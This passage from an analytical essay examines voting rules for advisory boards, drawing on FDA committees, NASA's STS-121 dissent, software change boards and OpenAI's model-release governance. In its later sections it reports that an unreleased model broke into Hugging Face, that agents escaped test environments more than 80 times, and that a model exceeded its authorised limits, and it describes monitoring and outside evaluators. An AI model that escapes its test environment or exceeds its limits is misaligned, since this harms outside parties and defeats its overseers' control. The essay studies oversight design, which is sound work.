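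The result depends on blame falling only on people who voted for a bad proposal. This may be realistic for medicines, because patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know which committee members voted against it. Each person's blame must also stay roughly constant as the committee grows. If 100 people share the blame and nobody remembers their names, each has less to fear. A secret ballot could remove individual blame, but it would also remove the public scrutiny that the FDA wants.

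Midjord and colleagues also looked at 174 FDA meetings and found that the chance of a yes vote fell by 1.3 percentage points with each additional member. The FDA may invite more experts to discuss more doubtful drugs, which could explain the drop. In Newham and Midjord's larger data set, after adjusting for question type and committee, the chance fell by only 0.4 points with ten additional members, which was not statistically significant. FDA committees still recommended most new drugs in the study of meeting transcripts, 67% before the change in voting and 72% after it.

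### When the FDA goes against its advisers

The FDA can approve a product its committee voted against, or reject one the committee supported. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the vote. The margin of the vote seems to matter, since in the study of meeting transcripts the agency followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. But high agreement does not show how much the votes influence the agency, because the committee and the agency's staff study much the same evidence and might have reached the same view independently.

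The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the vote after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that the committees had opposed and rejected a treatment that a committee had supported. The rate of disagreement between 2020 and 2024 was 16%. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen about 9% of the time, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of a change in policy.

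The fall in the number of meetings is clearer. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs, though he later seemed to retract this. The next drug meeting took place on 30 April 2026, nine months after the previous one. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that the members voted six to three against one cancer drug and seven to one for another.

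In July a panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides (small protein-like molecules), despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). That summer another committee voted nine to three against a cell therapy for a muscle disease and ten to three for a skin cancer treatment. The FDA then missed its own deadline for deciding on the cancer treatment, as BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* reports. A favourable vote therefore does not guarantee a company approval or a prompt decision.

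### The no-go votes on STS-121

An adviser who cannot block a decision can still put an objection on the record. Two senior NASA officials did this in June 2006 at the flight readiness review for space shuttle mission STS-121.

Three years earlier, foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and all seven astronauts died on the way back to Earth. More foam came off during the next mission, in 2005. NASA then removed one large piece of foam from the tank's design but left others, known as ice-frost ramps, unchanged while engineers worked on a replacement. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, recorded "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to fly.

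Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. They thought foam might damage the shuttle, but the crew could still return safely by waiting at the International Space Station for a rescue flight. Griffin accepted the risk to the shuttle partly because a delay would have left less time for the remaining missions before the fleet's planned retirement in 2010, and rushing them would also have been dangerous.

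The dissent over STS-121 did not delay the launch, but it ensured that Griffin, who had the authority to decide, knew about the objection and had to answer for overruling it. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, by contrast, engineers at a contractor had argued against launching in cold weather, but their objection never reached NASA's most senior managers. The STS-121 dissent also made clear that the disagreement was about the possible loss of a shuttle, not the expected loss of its crew, and Griffin defended his choice in public on those terms.

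Under the blame model, a recorded objection without a veto protects the dissenter if the flight fails and has little downside, because the flight goes ahead anyway. An official who receives many such objections may therefore struggle to tell serious warnings from self-protection. Specific reasons, such as the named part and the proposed redesign in this case, help. The official can also ask whether the dissenter would still say no if that vote alone could stop the flight.

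The shuttle Discovery took off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later. Its safe return is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose the chance of losing the shuttle was 1% if he was right about the risk and 5% if the dissenters were. A safe flight then multiplies the odds in Griffin's favour by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Twenty-one safe flights in a row would provide about as much evidence as one vote from a committee member who is right 70% of the time.

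A loss would have been stronger evidence, multiplying the odds in the dissenters' favour by five, but it would not have settled the matter either. Even a 1% risk sometimes leads to an accident, and taking that risk can be reasonable if delay would do enough harm. NASA had already made the mistake of relying on safe landings. Foam had hit shuttles on many flights before Columbia, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem because those shuttles all landed safely.

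## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

Griffin could launch the shuttle over the objections of his chief engineer and his chief of safety. OpenAI's chief executive has similar authority over AI models. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the board of directors may reverse the decision.

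The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An appendix describes each body's role. In the table, "not stated" means that the framework has no such rule, although OpenAI may have one in an internal document or in its board's rules.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board of directors |
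|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Company leaders from different functions | The chief executive or a designated person | Directors, with a Safety and Security Committee for oversight |
| Appointment | Leadership appoints the members and the chair | Chief executive may designate someone | Not stated |
| Term | One year for members, renewable | Not stated | Not stated |
| Status | Advisory | Binding | May reverse a decision |
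| Quorum | Not stated | One person decides | Not stated |
| Threshold | Not stated, but the chair makes final decisions | One person decides | Not stated |
| Proxies and alternates | Not stated | A designated person may decide | Not stated |
| Who can override it | Leadership | The board | Not stated |
| Publication of votes | Not stated | Reasons for the decision, but no vote | Not stated |

An advisory group can work without a quorum or a voting threshold if its chair decides what to recommend. But readers of the recommendation then cannot tell how many members supported it, or whether the chair went against most of them.

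### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. It may add slower "deep dive" evaluations, partly to check the automated tests, and these can involve human experts. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge how dangerous the model could be in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

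OpenAI distinguishes two levels of danger in each field. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For example, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

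A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves uncertain. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group reviews both reports and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. It can make three kinds of recommendation:

- release the model
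- evaluate the safeguards further
- add safeguards or change the conditions of release

None of these is a permanent refusal, so a mistaken objection may only delay OpenAI's release of a safe model. That is a reason to require more yes votes. The earlier threshold of six votes out of nine was based on the assumption that a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection. If a delay is only a fifth as harmful as losing a safe release, a false approval becomes 50 times as harmful as a false rejection, and the best threshold is seven.

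The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This could discourage members from asking for a long delay when a small restriction would do, or for tests whose value is hard to prove in advance.

### Two chances to make a mistake

The group must judge whether a dangerous model has reached the High level and whether its safeguards are adequate. The requirement for adequate safeguards applies only from the High level upwards, so if the group mistakenly rates the model below High, it does not go on to judge the safeguards.

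Suppose a committee of nine decides by simple majority whether a model is at the High level and whether its safeguards are adequate. Each member is right 70% of the time on each judgement, and the two judgements are independent. If a model is at the High level and has inadequate safeguards, the committee fails to recognise the level 9.9% of the time. It recognises the level but wrongly accepts the safeguards another 8.9% of the time (0.901 × 0.099). The total chance of a false approval is 18.8%, almost twice the rate for a single judgement.

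A committee can reduce this risk by treating a model as dangerous even when most members doubt that it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, reports that the company has sometimes taken a similar precaution, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

In the nine-member example, suppose three votes are enough to classify a model as High, while the judgement about safeguards still takes a simple majority. The members then miss a High model only 0.4% of the time, and the total chance of a false approval falls to 10.3%. But they also classify 53.7% of less capable models as High and have to review those models' safeguards too. This extra work may be acceptable if the second review is quick, but not if it delays every release for months.

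OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies that assess models the same way may still give the final decision to different people.

### What competitors have already released

The Safety Advisory Group also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor's model already lets people cause a certain kind of harm, releasing a similar one may add little danger. If 80% of the harm from a false approval would happen anyway because of the competitor's model, a false approval adds only twice the harm of a false rejection instead of ten times, and the best threshold for nine members falls from six votes to a simple majority.

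This reasoning could lead each company to lower its standards because the others have. OpenAI therefore sets conditions for reducing its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

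These conditions guard against a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It promises to share information supporting its claim to have stronger safeguards, which would let outsiders check at least that condition.

### The chair's final say

The chair of the Safety Advisory Group "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The framework does not say whether the chair decides only when members cannot agree or can also overrule a large majority.

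The difference matters a great deal. The next table assumes a group of a chair and eight others, each of whom is right 70% of the time. The chair follows their own judgement unless enough of the others disagree.

| Others who must disagree before the chair gives way | Accuracy of the group's recommendation |
|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 90.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 85.8% |
| 7 of 8 | 77.6% |
| All 8 | 71.7% |
| The chair never gives way | 70.0% |

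The first row is the same as a simple majority of nine, in which the chair's vote decides only when the others split four to four. A chair who gives way to any majority of the others can have the final say without making the recommendation less accurate. But a chair who gives way only when the other eight all agree makes them nearly useless.

Giving the chair the final say prevents ties and makes one person responsible for ensuring the group reaches a conclusion. A good chair can also give a specialist's objection more weight than it would get in a count of equal votes. The group could keep these benefits and still show leadership the members' views by sending each member's recommendation along with the chair's.

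Leadership also appoints the chair and the members. OpenAI says the one-year terms combine experience with fresh perspectives, since leadership can reappoint some members and replace others. Short terms also let leadership remove a persistent critic by waiting for the term to end.

If leadership replaced two of the nine members with people who always vote yes, and the group decided by simple majority, it would recommend 35.3% of unsafe models instead of 9.9%. It would object to only 2.9% of safe ones. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has chosen members this way. But a member who wants another term may hesitate to object, even if nobody intends to punish objections.

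All members of the Safety Advisory Group come from inside the company, and the framework does not require any of them to be independent of the team that built the model. US research ethics boards must include a member with no connection to the institution. The group may ask outside experts for an independent opinion on the evidence, but does not have to. It considers any opinion they give along with the other evidence.

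The group has more influence over the rules it applies than over the final decision. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and help determine what counts as High or Critical. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but leadership makes the final decision on those too.

### Deciding without the group

Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", that is, to block a decision by prolonging the debate. Members therefore can't prevent a release by staying away.

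The rule removes the protection that a quorum gives when too few members are available. Suppose the nine-member committee had a quorum of seven and decided by a majority of those present, and each member attended 80% of the time. The table compares refusing by default with leaving the decision to one official who is right 70% of the time.

| If the committee has no quorum | False approvals | False rejections |
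|---|---|---|
| The model stays unreleased | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| One official decides | 14.7% | 18.8% |

Letting the official decide halves the false rejections but more than doubles the false approvals. If half of the models are safe and a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, letting the official decide raises the average harm from 0.53 to 0.83. Letting the official decide is better if the two errors are equally harmful.

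A narrower exception would let leadership act alone only to restrict a model. Under OpenAI's fast-track procedure for emergencies in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the group considers the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Acting quickly has a clear safety benefit in such an emergency, but less benefit when the urgency comes from a product's launch date.

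### When leadership overrules a recommendation

An official may have good reasons to release a model after the group has advised against it, such as knowing about a new safeguard or judging that the members have exaggerated a small risk. But the official needs to be very accurate to justify overruling many independent judgements.

Suppose that the group requires six yes votes, with the same harms and prior odds as before. An official who judges the model safe, and is right with probability *q*, should combine that judgement with the evidence from the members' *y* yes votes and release the model only if

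(7/3)^(2*y* − 9) × *q*/(1 − *q*) > 10

| Yes votes from the group | Accuracy the official needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 81% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 99.2% |

The calculation assumes that the official's judgement is independent of the members'. An official who has read only the same two reports as the members may need to be even more cautious, while one who has seen new test results may have better reason to decide differently.

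It also assumes that the official knows how the members voted. An official who hears only that the group recommended against release can't tell a narrow objection from a unanimous one. If the official overrules one objection in ten regardless of the evidence, false approvals with a six-vote threshold rise from 2.5% to 12.3%. That is worse than the 9.9% for a simple majority whose advice the official always follows.

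OpenAI promises to keep a record of the group's decisions and reasons. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Employees can therefore find out if leadership released a model against the group's advice. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns.

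The public gets less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each field and its reasons for releasing the model. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this, and it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Researchers could compare the FDA's decisions with its committees' votes because both were public, but they cannot do the same for OpenAI from these documents alone.

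### What the board can reverse

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from leadership. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. This power is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's, but the framework does not require the board to approve a release in advance.

A board's power to reverse approvals prevents false approvals only if the board uses it. Suppose leadership follows the nine-member group's simple majority and so approves 9.9% of unsafe models. Suppose also that the board reviews some approvals using its own evidence, judges each model correctly 70% of the time, and reverses the approval if it judges the model unsafe.

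| Share of approvals the board reviews | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| One in five | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| All | 3.0% | 36.9% |

If the board reviews every approval, it prevents most of the remaining mistakes but also stops many safe models. Directors could do better than reviewing a random sample by reviewing only releases that the group opposed or that leadership decided on without it. They would need to know when this happens. The framework lets them require that information but does not oblige leadership to report every disagreement.

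The figures assume that a reversal comes early enough to prevent all the harm. If the board reverses a decision a month after release, OpenAI can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo an attack carried out in the meantime.

### Duties under Californian and European law

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

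OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is for regulators, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. A model can therefore pose a risk that OpenAI has to assess for regulators even if it does not threaten what the company defines as severe harm.

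OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. For this justification, it draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts.

These duties set a standard for the decision but do not add a new vote. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. The chair still settles the group's position, and the chief executive or a designated person still makes the decision.

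European law also involves the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU. Its directors oversee the models' systemic risks "for EU purposes". The framework does not explain what would happen if they objected to a release that leadership in the United States had approved. Any power to stop it would have to come from company law, the Irish company's own rules or some other document.

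The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Irish board also receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI promises to publish such changes, with reasons, within 30 days, and to assess the framework at least once a year. The public would therefore be able to see that a commitment had been weakened, but only after OpenAI had adopted the change.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

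In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Preparedness Framework to Astra, an unreleased model that might be more dangerous than the framework was designed to handle. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that tests over a few days showed large advances in Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI concluded from these results and from expert assessments on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day.

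OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It had paused work on Astra, as well as about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on models meant for release. OpenAI had not published the updated framework when Astra came out.

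The second reason for the rewrite was an accident during testing, in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring system on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It increases the computing power needed by about 20%. A fixed requirement leaves less to the judgement of whoever runs a test, which is useful when people have underestimated a model before.

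On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A restricted release like this fits the Safety Advisory Group's third option, which is to recommend different conditions instead of opposing a release.

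There appears to be no public record of how the group's members judged Astra or whether they agreed. The rewritten framework does not seem to have been published by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 appendix is the latest known description of who decides.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October launch of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during the tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

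The case shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch after poor test results. It is weak evidence about the voting rules, because either the group or leadership could have been the first to object. If the test results were clear enough, almost any procedure would have produced the same decision. A rule's effect is easier to see in a close case, where the decision depends on the number of votes required.

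OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, discusses a decision to hold back a model. It also describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company may review these decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

The word "may" leaves the group's role unclear. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group is responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for every release within the framework's scope. The newer description also covers earlier stages, so "may" could mean only that some internal steps do not need the group's attention, or it could mean that fewer decisions now reach the group. A published list of the decisions that must go to the group would settle the question.

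### A dispute about the staff behind the reports

Members of the group can assess a model well only if somebody prepares good evidence for them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

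The two accounts could differ partly because of different views on what counts as disbanding a team. A company can move people to new managers and still say the work continues. The useful facts for the release board are how many people prepare the two reports, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers are also responsible for launching the model on schedule.

If fewer people test a model and they miss a fault, their flawed report misleads every member of the Safety Advisory Group, even if the group's membership and rules stay the same.

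### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from the test environment.

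According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Estimating the risk of a single test would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

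The main accusation is about how OpenAI tested its models, and the attack happened before any decision to release the experimental model involved. A committee that votes only on public release would have met too late to prevent the attack, whatever its quorum or voting threshold. An AI model can do harm at an earlier stage than a drug, which patients normally cannot take until somebody has approved a trial.

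The Preparedness Framework covers some risks that arise before release. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs security controls during development, and before using it widely inside the company, OpenAI must protect against the model acting on its own. But someone has to recognise that an unfinished model has reached the High level. If the first careful assessment comes shortly before the planned release, an earlier test may already have given the model access to tools it can misuse.

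An approval committee could deal with this by voting at several points, such as before a large training run, before the first test with internet access and before public release. Each additional vote would take time and could stop safe work, so the committee could let staff approve routine tests within fixed limits and vote only on tests that exceed those limits. FERC similarly let its staff preserve the commission's options but left disputed decisions to the commissioners.

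### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Developers can give a release board better evidence by letting outsiders test their models. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These organisations will have access to some of the internal resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

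| Organisation | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help find and correct faults |

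Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. The four tasks overlap only partly, so one organisation may catch a fault that another misses. For example, Apollo's work includes records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and of how the company intervened, while Transluce examines whether OpenAI is running the right tests.

The four evaluators have limited independence. They all depend on OpenAI for access, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish them. According to ITPro's description of the agreements, the evaluators get access and can report their findings, but they have no vote on whether to release a model, so an evaluator who finds a serious fault has to persuade the people who decide, or the public.

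OpenAI connects these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord also calls for a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board. For a company without one, the accord could at least give some directors a duty to ask about safety. How much the committee can prevent will depend on whether management must show it the evaluators' findings before a release, and whether the release must wait for the committee's vote.

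## How far the evidence applies to AI release boards

The evidence on voting rules comes mostly from juries, student experiments, referendums, drug committees and company boards. None of the studies described so far involved a board deciding whether to release an AI model. How well their findings apply to such a board depends on whether its members judge independently, how accurate they are, whether their vote is binding, how much time they have to prepare, and whether they later learn if past approvals were right.

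### Five conditions

Members of a release board usually read the same test reports, and many work for the same company. They may all make the same mistake, as in the example of the flawed report, so the error rates calculated for nine independent members are too low for such a board.

Nobody seems to have measured how often members of an AI release board judge a model correctly, so the 70% in the running example is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. The table varies only the members' accuracy and keeps the rule of six yes votes out of nine. The last column gives the best threshold if half of all models are safe and a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection.

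| Accuracy of each member | False approvals | False rejections | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.9% | 51.7% | 8 |
| 70% | 2.5% | 27.0% | 6 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6 |

If members are right only 60% of the time, the board should require eight votes for approval, but it would then reject 93% of safe models. Better evidence would help such a board more than a different voting rule would.

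A board's vote also has less effect if the company can ignore it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that it is very difficult to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A company can contract to follow an external board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which does not decide on model releases.

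In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75%. The scores measure written policies, so actual practice may be better or worse.

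Members of AI release boards probably have little time to prepare. None of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues examined seemed to require full-time work, and the board at Axon, which makes police equipment, had two official meetings a year. Members who have only a few hours to read a long safety report may be more like the uninformed voters in the abstention example than the informed ones.

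Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn in this way.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If approval takes six yes votes from nine members, an absence has the effect of a no | Yes, by arithmetic | Only yes votes count towards the six |
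| With a quorum of seven, three members can block a decision by staying away | Yes, by arithmetic | Only six members remain |
| A person who casts several votes adds only one judgement | Yes, by arithmetic | The extra votes repeat the first |
| Members who vote in turn may follow earlier votes | Probably | Drug advisers, who also judge technical evidence, sometimes did |
| Members of larger groups have less reason to prepare | Probably | Each member does the reading alone, but everyone benefits |
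| Members who expect blame for a yes vote become more cautious | Probably, if others learn how they voted | Members of a release board also have reputations to protect |
| A required safety expert or outsider improves decisions | Probably | They may notice what others miss, though nobody has compared outcomes |
| Participation quorums reduce turnout by up to 14 percentage points | No | The figure comes from national votes, in which one person almost never matters |
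| Earlier votes change about 9% of later ones | No | The figure depends on the evidence and members of FDA committees |
| A very large group is almost always right | No | Members share evidence and may share its errors |
| Companies whose directors attend more earn higher returns | No | Profit does not measure whether a model is safe |

The arithmetic shows which way a rule changes the outcome. The size of the change depends on how accurate the members are and how correlated their errors are, and nobody knows either for a release board.

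### Evidence from software releases

Software companies approve changes to their products far more often than regulators approve reactors or drugs, so researchers have many more decisions to study. At some companies, a change advisory board from outside the development team must approve changes before they go live. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), by DORA, a research group at Google, tested whether this kind of approval helps. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software cooperate closely with those who run it.

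Almost 1,000 people answered the survey. DORA found them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that already knew about DevOps. Respondents reported how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. A change counted as failed if it degraded the service and needed a remedy, such as returning to the previous version.

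DORA used these four measures to sort respondents into groups. In the lowest group, which contained 12% of respondents, a change typically took one to six months to go live and 46–60% of changes failed. In the best group, a change took less than a day and at most 15% failed.

Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. Its data also supported a possible explanation for harm. Extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches of changes less often, and large batches are more likely to fail. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article by the software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes a similar result from DORA's surveys of 2014 to 2017, in which external approval was associated with slower delivery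 but was not correlated with the failure rate.

These are correlations from surveys, and the cause could run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A company might therefore create a board because its software is unreliable, and boards and failures would appear together in the survey even if the boards helped. Respondents also reported their own results, and some may not have known their exact failure rates.

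*Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used company records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 that firms classified as major. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

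The FCA saw this as a reason to question whether the boards provided real assurance, but a high approval rate does not prove that they were useless. Suppose that 6.8% of proposed major changes were faulty, and that a board rejected 10% of all proposals, including half of the faulty ones. Faulty changes would then make up 3.8% of those approved, the same as the observed rate. A board that caught no faulty changes would also produce this rate if 3.8% of proposals were faulty. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had existed for more than a year had fewer incidents, which is some evidence in favour of formal oversight.

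Ordinary software failures are common and usually reversible, so they are a weak guide to rare, severe harm. The best teams in DORA's survey restored service in less than an hour, but a company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, once other people have downloaded them.

Because severe harm is rare, a board's effect on it is also almost impossible to detect. If a board halved a failure rate of 30%, a study would need about 120 releases with a board and 120 without one to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the board halved a 1% risk of severe harm, the study would need about 4,700 releases in each group. DORA could have missed such a benefit, and its survey did not cover harm of this kind.

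DORA's *Streamlining change approval* draws on this research, but its advice is more favorable to release boards than the survey results suggest. It recommends peer review and automated tests for routine changes, and extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. It also keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade time to market against business risk, which is close to what a release board does. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, from a consultancy, similarly reports that good change management is associated with more reliable services, while sending every change to a board is not.

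Approving in small batches may be the most useful lesson for AI developers. A board can approve a release to a few hundred testers and vote again before a wider one, though it cannot approve a model in thousands of small pieces. Voting twice requires a second meeting and slows the launch.

### Speed and personal responsibility

Critics of formal votes argue that voting slows urgent fixes. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is relatively safe when the proposal is to release a new model, but it can be dangerous when the proposal is to repair or withdraw one already in use.

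The FCA's data offer some support for a faster procedure. Firms shortened some of the usual checks for about 33,000 emergency changes, and 1.5% of these caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for all changes. The FCA suggests that staff may have been especially careful, or that they recorded some new problems under the incident they were already fixing. But a fast procedure can become a way to avoid the normal one. Emergency changes were between 3% and 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms.

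Demand for fast decisions may grow as developers use AI to write more of their software. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. According to Google Cloud (2025), the survey found that AI use was still associated with less stable software, and that making more changes causes instability if automated tests and other controls are weak. A board that tried to vote on every change would soon fall behind or stop reading them.

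Another objection is that a vote lets individuals escape responsibility. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), which investigated British banks after a series of scandals, concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence" (New Statesman, 2013), after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the murder together. Britain later adopted a system that makes senior managers individually accountable, as the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee noted at a hearing.

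A memorandum to the same commission, *Banking culture and collective responsibility* (2013), argued that measures aimed at individuals were not enough. Middle- and lower-level staff together know more than chief executives or boards, so a firm also has to make it worthwhile for them to speak up. An executive who is personally accountable for a release may be careful but can still miss a fault that nobody reports.

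A company can combine a vote with personal responsibility by having the board vote and a named executive sign the release. The executive is then accountable for the decision, and each member is accountable for having read the evidence and given an honest opinion. Punishing members whenever an approved model causes harm would give them a reason to vote no every time, as in the blame model. Few AI developers have described an executive who could fill this role. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail.

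### A design for a nine-member board

The following rules combine the findings that seem most likely to apply:

- The board has four company leaders, three independent members from outside the company, and two safety evaluators, one of whom is the company's safety lead.
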